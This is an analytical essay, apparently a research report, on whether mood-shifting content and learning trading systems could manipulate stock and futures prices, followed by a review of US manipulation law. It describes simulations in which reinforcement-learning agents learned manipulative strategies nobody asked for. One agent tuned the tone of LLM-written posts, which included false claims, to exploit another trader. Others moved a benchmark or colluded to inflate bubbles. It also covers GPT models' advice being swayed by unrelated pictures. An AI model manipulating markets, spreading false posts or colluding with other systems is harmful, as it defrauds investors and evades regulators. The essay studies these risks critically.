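Case B depends on tone, and there is some evidence that the tone of AI-written posts spreads among investors. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (2025), Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on posts about US companies from June 2022 to December 2024. They compared Seeking Alpha, where editors review every article, with WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum where nobody reviews posts before they appear.

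On WallStreetBets, the sentiment of AI-written posts strongly predicted the sentiment of the comments that followed. Trading volume and volatility rose over the next five days, and the odds of the share reaching a 21-day high increased by 18%. On Seeking Alpha, the sentiment of AI-written articles did not spread to the comments in this way. Very bullish AI-written articles were followed by a rise of 35 basis points over the next week, with no later reversal, which suggests the articles contained useful information.

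The WallStreetBets results look more like contagious enthusiasm, but the enthusiasm may have come before the AI-written posts. The measured likelihood that a post was AI-written was 44% to 55% higher after periods of heavy buying by individual investors. People who were already excited about a share may have used AI to write about it, and might have kept trading it heavily even without the posts. An experiment that randomly varied the tone of accurate posts would be much better evidence for Case B.

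### Do machine investors have moods?

Trading software now reads such posts too, and many people ask language models for financial advice. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested whether irrelevant pictures could influence that advice. The main experiment used eight of OpenAI's GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4.

In each trial the model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid or lost $10. A good stock paid 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. The model was not told which kind it had, but could infer it from earlier results. A good stock earns $5 on average and a bad one loses $5, so the stock is the better choice only when the probability that it is good exceeds 80%.

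Before choosing, each model saw a picture, such as a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described the past events it brought to mind. The instructions stated that the picture was unrelated to the investment. Even so, the models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive pictures than after negative ones. Their estimates of the probability that the stock was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct values.

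This is a fair counterpart to mood, whether or not the model feels anything, because the picture changed the model's choice without changing its stated belief about the asset. Zheng attributes the effect to associations the picture calls up. The statistical link between picture and choice largely disappeared after accounting for how positive the model's own description was. Extra training on invented restaurant reviews had a similar effect. A model trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for one trained on negative reviews.

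The experiment probably overstates the risk to a real trading system, which would not normally describe its associations with a photograph. The GPT-5 models were also less affected than the older ones, so the weakness may be shrinking as models improve. But while people may react differently to the same song, investors who consult the same model could all get the same biased advice. Zheng warns that such shared cues could cause buying or selling unrelated to the assets' value. A fund trying to move prices through mood might therefore have more success putting cheerful pictures on pages that AI advisers read than changing the music people hear, though nobody has yet shown that the pictures would move a real price.

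### What a $500,000 gain would require

If the fund doubles its position to $1 billion and its content moves the index five basis points in the right direction, it gains $500,000 before costs. If buying and selling cost two basis points each, as in the earlier example, the fund keeps $100,000.

But that example assumed a position half the size, and larger orders move prices further. A common rule of thumb is that the cost in basis points grows with the square root of the order size. Doubling the position would then raise each cost from 2 to about 2.8 basis points, and the fund would lose roughly $66,000. To avoid that loss, it would have to trade more cheaply or change mood more.

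The next question is how many people the content must influence. A simple model of the price change is

price change = M × N × t × d / V

Here N is the number of people the content reaches, t is the share of them who trade that day, and d is the average extra amount that each of those traders buys because of the content. V is the value of the whole market, and M is the rise in that value for each extra dollar of net buying. The estimate below depends on these assumptions:

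- **Market value (V):** $60 trillion, a round figure for US shares.
- **Price response (M):** 5, which is roughly what the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 for money flowing into the US stock market. Many economists would expect less. A sudden burst of buying might have a larger effect for an hour or two, so the table also shows 25.
- **Share who trade that day (t):** 5%, which is a guess and probably generous.
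- **Direction:** everyone who responds buys more, and nobody's reaction cancels anyone else's.

Five basis points of $60 trillion is $30 billion, so the content must produce $6 billion of extra buying if M is 5, or $1.2 billion if M is 25.

| People reached | People trading that day | Extra buying per trader if M = 5 | Extra buying per trader if M = 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 50,000 | $120,000 | $24,000 |
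| 10 million | 500,000 | $12,000 | $2,400 |
| 100 million | 5 million | $1,200 | $240 |

For comparison, JPMorgan estimated that individual investors bought $4.7 billion more shares than they sold on April 3, 2025, the most in at least a decade. If M is 5, the fund's music would have to cause more net buying than that.

The Facebook experiment gives a rough idea of how much each person might respond. If a typical trader's daily net buying has a standard deviation of $5,000, and content shifts it by 0.02 standard deviations, the largest effect the experiment found on users' words, each trader would buy an extra $100. This estimate is generous because it assumes that content changes what people buy as much as what they write. Even with an audience of 100 million, the effect would have to be 12 times as strong if M is 5, or 2.4 times as strong if M is 25. At its original strength, the fund would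 need to reach 1.2 billion or 240 million people, respectively.

Any of these inputs could be badly wrong, but a fund with a modestly popular music app is very unlikely to move the S&P 500 through its listeners' moods. The owner of one of the largest social networks could have the necessary reach, but it would need evidence that its users' moods affect their trading. If it made $100,000 a day after costs, it would make $25 million over a year of 250 trading days.

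Moving the price of a small company's shares takes far less buying. If each dollar of net buying adds one dollar to the value of a $1 billion company, $500,000 would move the price by five basis points. That is an extra $100 from each of 5,000 traders. But a fund that held $5 million of the shares would gain only $2,500 before costs. The traders would also all have to choose that company. The commentary in Case B could direct them to it, but a playlist gives them no reason to buy one company's shares over another's.

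## Do learning systems find manipulative strategies that nobody asked for?

In simulated markets, they do. Software that researchers rewarded only for profit has learned to distort a benchmark price, and groups of trading programs have learned to inflate bubbles together. The evidence that software can learn to steer other traders through the tone of its posts is weaker. It comes mainly from one experiment, whose main result could be due to chance.

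The experiments on people left it doubtful that changing someone's mood changes how they trade. In a simulation, the researcher programs the other traders and decides how they will react, so the simulation tests only whether a learning system will find that reaction and exploit it.

Early simulations built in much of the manipulative strategy. In a 2016 conference paper, Enrique Martínez-Miranda and two co-authors defined the manipulative moves in advance, so the software learned only when to use them. In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random strategies and repeatedly keeps and recombines the best ones. It discovered a pump and dump by trading against software that followed price trends. In a pump and dump, a trader drives up the price of an asset they own and then sells it to the people drawn in.

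### A trading agent that can post

Byrd's experiment most closely resembles the hypothetical fund. A simulated exchange replayed every Nasdaq order from five days for eight large companies and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Two experimental traders added their own orders. The exchange matched these with the historical orders, so a large enough purchase would raise the price, as in a real market.

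One of the two was the learning agent. About every 30 seconds, it received its current holdings and a series of recent snapshots of the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, and then produced two numbers. The first, between −2 and 2, set how many thousand shares to buy or sell, though the agent could hold or sell short at most 1,000 shares. The second, between −1 and 1, set the tone of its next post. Its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value since its previous action.

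Ordinary Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimate, which is hard to do when an action can be any number in a range. Byrd therefore used a method called TD3. One neural network, the actor, proposes the two numbers, and two others, the critics, each estimate the total reward Q that will follow. After each step the critics move their estimates towards

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

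The symbols are the same as in the Q-learning formula, except that a′ is now the action the actor would take in the new state. Using the lower of the two estimates makes the agent less likely to overrate an action that was just lucky. The actor then shifts its outputs towards actions that the critics score more highly. The method treats tone and order size alike, as numbers that training adjusts according to how the portfolio does afterwards.

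The software converted the second number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and prompted Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, to write a post as an opinionated stock analyst who felt that way about the stock. After the agent chose a very high value for Apple, the model generated a post telling readers to expect a "MAJOR MOONSHOT".

The only reader was the other experimental trader, which Byrd calls the sentiment agent. About once a minute, it took a random sample of recent posts from a feed that Llama had filled with commentary on the historical orders. A second language model labelled each post as positive, neutral or negative and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The sentiment agent added up the confidence for each label and adopted the label with the highest total. It then traded as if the price would soon move in the same direction as the feed's mood.

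Byrd ran 180 trials in which the learning agent could not post and 180 in which it could. The table gives the agent's average daily profit in rounded dollars.

| Symbol | Could not post | Could post | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Apple | 570 | 893 | +323 |
| AMD | 437 | 1,200 | +762 |
| Amazon | 773 | 1,086 | +312 |
| Alphabet | 742 | 299 | −443 |
| Intel | 95 | 117 | +22 |
| Nvidia | 751 | 1,273 | +521 |
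| Palantir | 33 | −15 | −48 |
| SPY | 568 | 1,032 | +464 |
| Tesla | 826 | 1,344 | +518 |
| **Average** | **533** | **803** | **+270** |

Profit rose by about 50% on average, with gains in seven of the nine symbols. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to push the sentiment agent into trades that helped it profit.

### Could the gain be chance?

Byrd reports no significance test, but the published averages and standard deviations allow a rough one. Within a typical symbol, profits had a standard deviation of about $1,865 when the agent could not post and $1,876 when it could. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

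√(1,865²/180 + 1,876²/180) ≈ $197

The gain of $270 is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two. Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 17% of the time. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about $120 a day to a gain of about $660. The count of seven symbols out of nine is not much stronger evidence, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads in nine tosses 9% of the time.

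This calculation could understate or overstate the evidence for a gain. Both conditions used the same stocks and days, so comparing them day by day might remove much of the noise and make the gain clearer. But nine stocks and five days make only 45 combinations, so the 180 trials must include many repeats of the same market history, which contain less information than 180 separate days would.

The sentiment agent's losses raise another doubt. It lost an average of $17.30 a day when the learning agent could not post, and only $2.45 more when posting was allowed. Each trader's gain in this market is another's loss, so nearly all of the extra $270 must have come from the replayed historical orders. This could happen in principle if cheerful posts led the sentiment agent to buy, its buying raised the price, and the learning agent then sold to the historical buyers for more.

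But the sentiment agent seems to have traded on a small scale. Its daily results varied by about $140, compared with nearly $1,900 for the learning agent, so it may not have moved prices enough to explain the gain. Some of the learning agent's results also match to the cent across the two conditions, so the posts probably changed nothing in those trials. Its best result in Palantir was a profit of $690.00 in both conditions, and its worst in SPY was a loss of $3,344.45 in both.

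The experiment also lacks a control in which the agent's posts have a random tone. Extra posts of any kind change what the sentiment agent sees and might make its trading more erratic and easier to exploit. If random posts raised profits just as much, the agent would not have learned to manipulate anyone. It would also help to know how often the agent posted cheerfully while holding shares and gloomily while short, but Byrd reports only the profits.

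Finally, Byrd trained the agent on one hour of trading, repeated five times, and then measured its profit on the same hour. In an earlier run, without the posts or the sentiment agent, average profit was $518 in the training hour but only $20 in a later half-hour of the same day, so most of the skill did not carry over to new data. A real fund always trades on new data, and the experiment did not test whether the agent's use of tone would carry over.

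### What the design supplied

Even if the gain is real, Byrd had already given the agent a way to post, and one of its two outputs only set the tone. The agent had to learn which tone to use and when, but it did not have to come up with posting or discover that tone might matter. The hypothetical fund gives its system the same advantage by letting it control content. A system that could only place orders would first have to find some way to reach an audience.

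The sentiment agent was also an easy target because it followed a fixed rule and could not learn that the feed had become misleading. People and other learning systems that lose money by following a source may stop relying on it. Byrd proposes replacing the sentiment agent with one that learns, which would show how much manipulation a feed can contain before its readers ignore it.

The experiment tested whether software can exploit a trader that responds to tone, and no human mood was involved. That makes it closer to Case B than to Case C, but Case B requires accurate posts, and these were inaccurate. In one, the language model falsely claimed that someone had unloaded 10,000 shares within minutes. It also accused unnamed traders of a pump and dump.

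Neither the prompt nor the reward required false statements, but the reward didn't penalise them. A deployer that intended to run Case B with a careless language model could therefore end up running Case A.

As its title suggests, *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (Byrd, 2025) is about manipulation that no one planned. In earlier work on orders instead of posts, Byrd found that a learning agent can discover spoofing by accident. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts.

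### Losing money to move a benchmark

A system that could only trade provides stronger evidence that a profit reward is enough to produce manipulation. Rauterberg and colleagues built a simulated market in which the learning system also held a contract tied to a benchmark, a published figure that other contracts use as their price. For example, such a contract might be an agreement to sell a large block of shares at the day's average price, whatever that turns out to be.

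Their benchmark was the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP:

VWAP = Σ pᵢqᵢ / Σ qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the price of trade i and qᵢ is the number of shares in it, so large trades count for more.

Suppose other people trade 90,000 shares at $10.00 in a day. A trader who has agreed to sell 500,000 shares at the VWAP buys another 10,000 at an average of $10.50. The VWAP rises to $10.05, which adds $25,000 to the proceeds of the contract. If the trader later resells the 10,000 shares at $10.00, they lose $5,000 on those shares, and the scheme's net profit is $20,000.

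The contract removes the unraveling problem because the trader can lose money on the purchases as long as the larger position gains more. The fund in Case C uses the same structure, but with content instead of loss-making purchases. In both cases, the trader spends a small amount to move a price on which a much larger position depends.

The systems learned to trade heavily at a loss, which moved the benchmark and earned them more on the contract than they lost on the trades. Rauterberg says the same trading would plausibly be unlawful manipulation if a person had done it intentionally, although the systems had no goal except profit.

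The researchers trained systems with two methods. A deep Q-network chooses from a fixed set of actions, while deep deterministic policy gradient, a forerunner of TD3, can choose any value in a range. Both systems learned to move the benchmark, and Rauterberg counts them as two separate "proofs" that learning systems can develop such strategies. Having both results makes it unlikely that the outcome depended on a quirk of one training method. But both systems learned in the same kind of simulated market, so their success is weaker evidence that the strategy would work in a real one.

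The background traders in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) were "zero-intelligence" traders, which place orders by a simple random rule and do not adapt. Professional traders who saw someone repeatedly overpaying before a benchmark was set might sell to that person, making the scheme more expensive. But they would have little reason to report it. As Rauterberg points out, people who trade directly with the manipulator tend to gain from the manipulator's bad trades. The main losers are third parties with the opposite exposure to the benchmark, who may never have traded with the manipulator.

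### Buying slowly and selling at once

A trader can sometimes profit without an outside contract if buying in small pieces raises the price by more than selling everything at once lowers it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tests whether a learning system that must end with no shares can find this strategy.

In their simulation, the price S at step t follows

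Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + f(vₜ) + σξₜ

f(v) = θ · sign(v) · |v|^δ

The number v is the amount bought, or a negative number for the amount sold. The function f gives the lasting effect of the trade on the price, and θ sets its overall size. The last term in the first equation is random noise, whose scale σ is the volatility. The trader also pays a temporary cost that grows with the size of each order. Everything the trader buys over the 21 steps must also be sold, so

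v₁ + v₂ + … + v₂₁ = 0

This round-trip condition means that the trader cannot profit just by owning something that happens to rise in value.

The exponent δ determines whether manipulation is profitable. If δ were 1, ten purchases of one share would raise the price exactly as much as one sale of ten shares lowered it, and a round trip would lose money at the trading costs in this model. Tsaknaki and colleagues set δ at 0.1. Ten one-share purchases then raise the price by 10θ, while one sale of ten shares lowers it by only 10^0.1θ, or about 1.26θ.

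The learning system was not given this formula. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last step. Tsaknaki and colleagues then ran the learned strategy 1,000 times at each of three levels of volatility. At the two lower levels, it made a small but statistically significant profit.

The learned strategy showed no reliable profit at the highest level. That level was also the realistic one, since the researchers had derived it from Microsoft's share price, and the other two were less than a fifth as large. Even strategies that the researchers computed with full knowledge of the formula showed no reliable profit at that level. The learned strategy may still have been profitable on average. But if its true profit was the same as at the lower levels, confirming it would take about 30,000 runs instead of 1,000. Regulators looking for manipulation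 would face the same difficulty.

At the middle level, the learning system did better than a more conventional method that started with the correct formula for the price but had to estimate θ, δ and the trading cost from data. With 500 sample trades, the conventional method's estimates were so poor that it lost money on average. With 5,000, it made a small profit, but less than the learning system had made after 500 rounds of practice. A firm could therefore deploy a system that finds a profitable way to manipulate a market, even though its analysts had studied the same market and found none.

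However, the reward formula counts the value of what the system buys at each step as a gain, even though a purchase costs money. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that this favours buying first, and found that the system sells first if they reverse the sign. When the system buys first, the round-trip condition forces it to sell by the end. The design therefore supplied part of the pump and dump, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the benchmark study that a plain profit reward is enough to produce manipulation.

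The best manipulative position also depends on the exponent, and it shrinks as the exponent approaches 1. The square-root rule used earlier for trading costs corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. Tsaknaki and colleagues found that a learning system can find a manipulative opportunity where one exists and the noise is low enough. They do not claim that learning creates opportunities that the market lacks.

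### Systems that learn together

The simulations so far each had one learning system, but real markets may contain many, and they can adapt to one another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies several programs that each receive private information about an asset's value. If they all trade aggressively on the information, the price soon reflects it and none of them earns much, so they earn more by all holding back, as members of a cartel do. The programs learned to hold back "without agreement, communication, or intent".

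They did so in two ways, depending on how noisy the market was. When there was little noise, the programs learned a price trigger, as Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. If one program traded too aggressively, the price crossed a threshold and the others traded aggressively too in response, which cut everyone's profits. Each program therefore did better over time by holding back.

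When noise was high, the programs avoided trading aggressively because of a flaw in how they learned. If a program trades aggressively and loses money through bad luck, it lowers Q, its estimate of what aggressive trading is worth. It then trades aggressively less often, so it rarely gets the experience that would correct the estimate. After a lucky gain, the program repeats the action and soon learns what it is really worth. Over time, the unlucky losses leave the programs too cautious, and their shared caution is profitable. Goldstein calls this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the first "artificial intelligence". At moderate levels of noise, neither mechanism produced much collusion.

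Holding back is not manipulation in the sense used here, since the programs trade less and do not push the price anywhere. But the second mechanism suggests that looking for a plan inside a learning system can mislead. A search of these programs would find a table of estimates, some of them too low, and nothing that represented a cartel.

In a second project, the same researchers let the programs plan, which means predicting how a trade now will change the market later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains trend-followers and arbitrageurs with limited means. When good news arrives, the programs buy more than it justifies. The rise attracts the trend-followers, and the programs sell as the price returns to what the asset is worth. They can also drive a price too low and profit from the recovery.

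The large trader in Zhou and Mei's model exploited trend-followers in much the same way, but acted alone. A group faces two further obstacles. Once the bubble is large, each member does better by selling before the others, so the plan no longer suits everyone as it did at the start. If a member deserts before the bubble has grown, the others can do little to punish it, because it does not yet have much profit to lose.

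The programs overcame both obstacles by combining several price triggers, again without communicating. Where trend-following was strong, they learned to create bubbles and profit from them. Manipulation through other people's reactions can therefore emerge even when it requires several steps and several participants. This kind of manipulation depends on planning, which the simpler programs in the first project lacked.

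Of the traders in these markets, the trend-followers are most like investors with moods, because they buy for a reason unrelated to the asset's value. But in the model they buy after every rise, whereas an investor who has heard a cheerful song may do nothing. If the investor does nothing, a planning system has nothing to exploit, however far ahead it can plan.

### From simulations to real markets

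Goldstein argues that these results should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do. A student may behave differently in a laboratory than with their own savings, but being in an experiment does not itself change how a trading program behaves. This is a fair point about the learning systems, but the rest of the market is still simulated, and the profits came from traders whose behaviour the researchers had chosen. The same program could learn something different against people who notice they are losing and change what they do.

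A real market also gives a system far fewer chances to practise. Byrd's agent took about 600 actions in five passes through one hour, and the sentiment agent could react to a post within a minute or so. In Case C, by the earlier estimate, a system with one trial a day could need years to detect even an effect of ten basis points. Tsaknaki and colleagues found no reliable profit at realistic volatility even though their system's own trades moved the price directly, and an indirect path through mood should be harder to find.

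A fund could speed up learning by training its system in a simulator first. If the simulated investors responded to music, the system would learn to use music, whether or not real investors do. It might then keep changing the playlist in the real world for no profit. Such a system would have a manipulative strategy but would not have created an artificial price.

A system built on a large language model might not need to discover the strategy by trial and error. Its training text probably includes published research on sunshine, music and share prices, so it could start from the idea that mood moves markets and choose content accordingly. None of these simulations tests this. Byrd's agent used a language model only to write posts, while a separate network with no knowledge of language chose the tone. If the language model also chose the tone, the slow pace of learning in real markets would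 offer less protection.

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a learning system that taught itself to manipulate a real market. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot look for learned manipulation in market records. Even a firm that reads through its own system's orders might see nothing unusual unless it compares them with the playlist, because in Case C the orders are ordinary purchases and sales of index futures.

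## Is changing investors' mood a manipulative act under US law?

Changing investors' mood is probably not a manipulative act under US law, even if someone does it to profit from the change in price. The main prohibitions require deception, and playing investors a sad song gives them no false information about a share. A broader prohibition on manipulating futures prices might apply, but only if a court accepted that a price moved by mood is artificial.

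To consider the manipulative act apart from the guilty state of mind, suppose a human manager runs the hypothetical fund without software. The manager goes short, chooses the false rumours, gloomy sentences or slow songs, and admits to wanting the index to fall. If this manager has committed no manipulative act, neither has a fund whose software does the same thing, whether or not the software can form intent.

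### What the statutes forbid

Two statutes matter because the content would affect share prices while the fund trades futures. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the Securities Exchange Act, which covers shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures, including those on a broad index such as the S&P 500.

| Provision | Conduct it forbids |
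|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that moves a security's price or creates active trading in it, for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(4) | A false or misleading statement about a security by someone who is trading it, for the purpose of inducing others to trade |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b), with Rule 10b-5 | A manipulative or deceptive device in connection with the purchase or sale of a security |
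| Commodity Exchange Act, section 6(c)(1), with Rule 180.1 | A manipulative or deceptive device in connection with a future, swap or commodity sale, including false market reports |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 6(c)(3) | Manipulating the price of a future, swap or commodity, or attempting to |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | The same conduct as a crime, along with cornering a commodity and knowingly sending false market reports |

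Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading "Manipulation of security prices", does not mention falsehood. A buyer can violate it with real purchases if their purpose is to get others to trade. But it applies to "a series of transactions", and in Case C the songs, not the manager's trades, influence other investors. Those trades are also in index futures, and a future on a broad index is not a security.

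Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote under section 10(b), bans schemes to defraud, untrue or misleading statements of material fact, and practices that operate as a fraud. The Supreme Court warned in 1980 that section 10(b) may be a catch-all, "but what it catches must be fraud" (quoted in Leder, 2023, *Gaming The System*).

The futures statute repeats the phrase "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in a paragraph of the U.S. Code's *Prohibition regarding manipulation and false information*. That paragraph also helps the fund, because the CFTC's rules under it cannot make traders reveal private information that might affect the price, unless something they have said would mislead without it. A futures trader who says nothing can therefore usually keep a position secret. A separate provision of the U.S. Code repeats the wording of Rule 10b-5 for futures on "a group or index of securities",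 which are what the fund trades.

Of the two remaining futures provisions, section 6(c)(3) makes it unlawful "to manipulate or attempt to manipulate" a price, and section 9(a)(2) of the same act makes that a crime. Neither defines manipulation or mentions deception.

### Why an unfair price is not enough

*Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977) is the main reason section 10(b) depends on deception. Santa Fe owned about 95% of a lumber company and used a procedure in Delaware law to buy out the other shareholders at $150 a share. Those shareholders said their shares were worth at least $772. The Supreme Court ruled against them because Santa Fe had disclosed the relevant facts and an unfair price is not in itself fraud.

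The Court also described manipulation as practices, such as wash sales, matched orders and rigged prices, that mislead investors "by artificially affecting market activity". In a wash sale, a trader secretly sells to themselves. In matched orders, people arrange equal purchases and sales in advance. Both make other investors think more people want the share than really do.

The Court went further in *Schreiber v. Burlington Northern* (1985), which concerned a different section of the same act. Burlington had offered to buy shares in El Paso Gas, then dropped the offer and made a smaller one. Shareholders received less, and one sued. The Court held that conduct is not "manipulative" without misrepresentation or nondisclosure. Economists would class a dropped takeover bid as action-based manipulation if the bidder meant to profit from the price change, so a method can be manipulation in economics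 and still be lawful. But Burlington acted openly, whereas the manager in Case C hides why the songs are sad.

### Can a real trade be manipulative?

A wash sale gives a false picture of demand, but it is harder to say what is false about a genuine purchase. Courts disagree about whether a trader's purpose alone can make a genuine trade manipulative.

Two appeals courts have required more than purpose. In both *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001) and *ATSI v. Shaar* (2007), investors held notes or preferred stock that converted into more shares if the share price fell, and were accused of short selling to push the price down. The Third Circuit said in *GFL* that a manipulator must put inaccurate information into the market or create a false impression of supply and demand. The Second Circuit said in *ATSI* that short selling, even in large amounts, is not manipulative by itself.

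The D.C. Circuit has taken a broader view. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), executives at a brokerage had kept a stock's price up by bidding high and buying shares nobody else wanted. Their purchases were real, but the court upheld the SEC's finding of manipulation and accepted that conduct can be illegal "solely because of the actor's purpose." It followed the same reasoning in *Koch v. SEC* (2015), where an investment adviser had bought thinly traded bank shares near the end of the day to raise their closing prices.

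In *SEC v. Masri* (2007), a New York trial judge proposed that, to show a trade was manipulative, the SEC must prove that the trader would not have made it but for the wish to affect the price. The Second Circuit moved closer to this position in a 2021 case against Credit Suisse, when it said that manipulative intent can turn otherwise legitimate trades into manipulation. *Markowski* may now carry less weight, because the court in that case deferred to the SEC's reading of the statute, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in that way.

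The case against the broader view, which Millar and Pantano make in *Open Market Manipulation*, is that an order shows only that someone will trade a certain quantity at a certain price, not why. If that is true, the order cannot deceive anyone. Millar and Pantano defend clients against manipulation charges, so they have an interest in the answer, but their argument is serious. The usual reply is that investors also assume prices come from the natural interplay of supply and demand, and a trader who rigs the price exploits that assumption.

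GameStop is the best-known example of the problem. In January 2021, users of a Reddit forum urged one another to buy shares in the struggling video game retailer, partly to hurt the hedge funds that were shorting it. Leder reports that the price rose about 2,700% between its low on January 8 and its high on January 28, and that hedge funds lost an estimated $12.5 billion that month. SEC staff later concluded that positive sentiment, more than short sellers buying to close their positions, had sustained the rise for weeks. But the purchases were real, and the users said openly what they were doing. According to Leder, nobody had been held liable under federal securities law as of 2023, and there appears to have been no such ruling by late 2026.

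A later episode is closer to Case C. In May 2024 Keith Gill, the best-known of the GameStop investors, posted a drawing of a man leaning forward in a chair. The drawing did not mention any company, but GameStop's shares rose 74% the next day. An investor sued, alleging that Gill had quietly bought options beforehand, but withdrew the suit within days, so no court ruled on it. But the drawing did carry a message, since Gill's followers understood it to mean that he was back.

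Even the broader view may not cover the trades in Case C. The traders in *Markowski* and *Koch* used purchases to push up a price, and would have had little reason to buy otherwise. The manager in Case C sells index futures because they are about to fall, which is an ordinary reason to sell. A court would have to treat the song as the manipulative act and apply a rule that judges developed for trades.

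### When is a price artificial?

Prosecutors have a better route under the futures statute's ban on price manipulation, because it has long covered conduct that involves no lie. A trader who corners wheat, for example, buys so much that short sellers must pay whatever the trader asks. In *Cargill v. Hardin* (1971), an appeals court wrote that the methods of manipulation are "limited only by the ingenuity of man."

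Courts generally ask whether the defendant could influence the price, whether they specifically intended to, whether the price was artificial, and whether the defendant caused the artificial price. The difficult question is whether the price was artificial.

*CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) concerned DRW, a trading firm that held interest rate futures. The exchange set each day's settlement price partly from bids placed in a 15-minute window, including bids that nobody accepted. DRW's bids in that window raised the settlement price and so the value of its position. According to Millar and Pantano, the CFTC argued that it could prove the price was artificial just by showing that DRW had meant to affect it. The judge said that this had "no basis in law or logic". DRW believed that the contract was worth more than the market price, and any trader who disagreed could have sold to it. The judge found no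 artificial price and ruled for DRW.

*Wilson* makes Case C difficult to prosecute. Suppose a cloudy morning and a sad playlist each lower the index by three basis points. Nobody would call the price on the cloudy morning artificial. The price after the playlist differs only in that someone wanted it to fall, and the court in *Wilson* rejected the idea that intent can make a price artificial.

The CFTC's 1982 decision in *Indiana Farm Bureau* offers one answer. It focused more on the causes of a price than on its level, and treated a price as artificial if a factor that is not a legitimate part of supply and demand helped to produce it. Under this test, a court could decide that weather is a legitimate influence but that a playlist designed to depress investors is not. The court could distinguish *Wilson*, where DRW had made bids it was willing to honour, because it would be judging the method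 as well as the motive. But it would still need a reason for calling the playlist illegitimate, and it would not find one in the statute or the earlier cases.

The manager might also make the price more accurate, which would weaken the prosecution's case. If the index should be at 5,000 and general cheerfulness has lifted it to 5,002.5, sad songs that lower it by five basis points bring it back to 5,000, even though the manager's reasons for moving it were selfish.

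If the CFTC charged the manager with attempted manipulation, it would not have to prove that the price moved, so it would not need to settle whether mood affects the S&P 500, on which the evidence is thin. It would still have to prove that the manager intended to create a particular price and took a step towards doing so, and persuade the court that the intended price was artificial.

### False posts and hidden positions

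Case A is ordinary fraud if the required state of mind is present. The claim that a healthy bank has run out of cash is false and matters to investors. Those who believe it will sell the bank's shares, which satisfies the requirement that the deception be "in connection with" a purchase or sale of a security. Section 9(a)(4) might not apply to a fund that trades only index futures, because the section covers only people who trade the security they lie about. Rule 10b-5 has no such limit, and the futures statute's ban on false market reports probably also applies.

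Prosecutors have also pursued people for misleading posts about their own trading. In *United States v. Constantinescu*, the government alleges that traders with large social media followings bought shares, promoted them in misleading posts and secretly sold them, making $114 million. The trial judge dismissed the charges in March 2024. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge thought the alleged scheme had deprived followers only of information about the traders' intentions, not of money or property. Guan (2024) warned in *Fraud on the Social Media Market* that the case called the long-standing ban on pump-and-dump schemes into question.

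The Fifth Circuit reinstated the charges in October 2025. In *United States v. Constantinescu*, Judge Engelhardt (2025) held that tricking people into buying shares is a scheme to obtain their money, even if the shares are worth what they paid. One defendant has pleaded guilty. The others deny the charges, and the case had no trial date as of April 2026.

The appeal did not settle whether any of the posts was false or important enough to count, because the defendants conceded for the purposes of the appeal that the indictment alleged deception. In *Case Status*, one defendant, Matlock, argues that posts such as "holding" or "adding" describe the speaker and not the company, and that the rest is opinion and puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Juries have been less receptive to this kind of argument. Bloomberg's *Penny Stock Promoter ‘Alexander Delarge’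 Liable to SEC for Fraud* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a civil jury in New York found that Steven Gallagher, who promoted penny stocks on Twitter, had committed fraud involving 31 of them.

The prosecution of Andrew Left is more relevant to Case B. Left's firm, Citron Research, published opinions about companies, often after betting that their shares would fall. Prosecutors objected to how quickly Left traded against his published opinions. In one instance he posted favourably about the chipmaker Nvidia and sold within two hours, according to the Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*. The department also accused him of misstating his position when he spoke on the television channel CNBC. The government's case did not rest on Citron's reports being untrue, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist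 Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*.

Left had published a disclaimer that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors replied that someone who knows they will trade should not write that they may. The jury asked about the disclaimer, and the judge's instructions covered half-truths, statements that mislead because of what they leave out. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* traces that instruction to *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court case about opinions in a company's registration statement. Under *Omnicare*, an honest opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if it omits facts about its basis that a reader would expect it to include, such as a lawyer's advice that the company's conduct was illegal.

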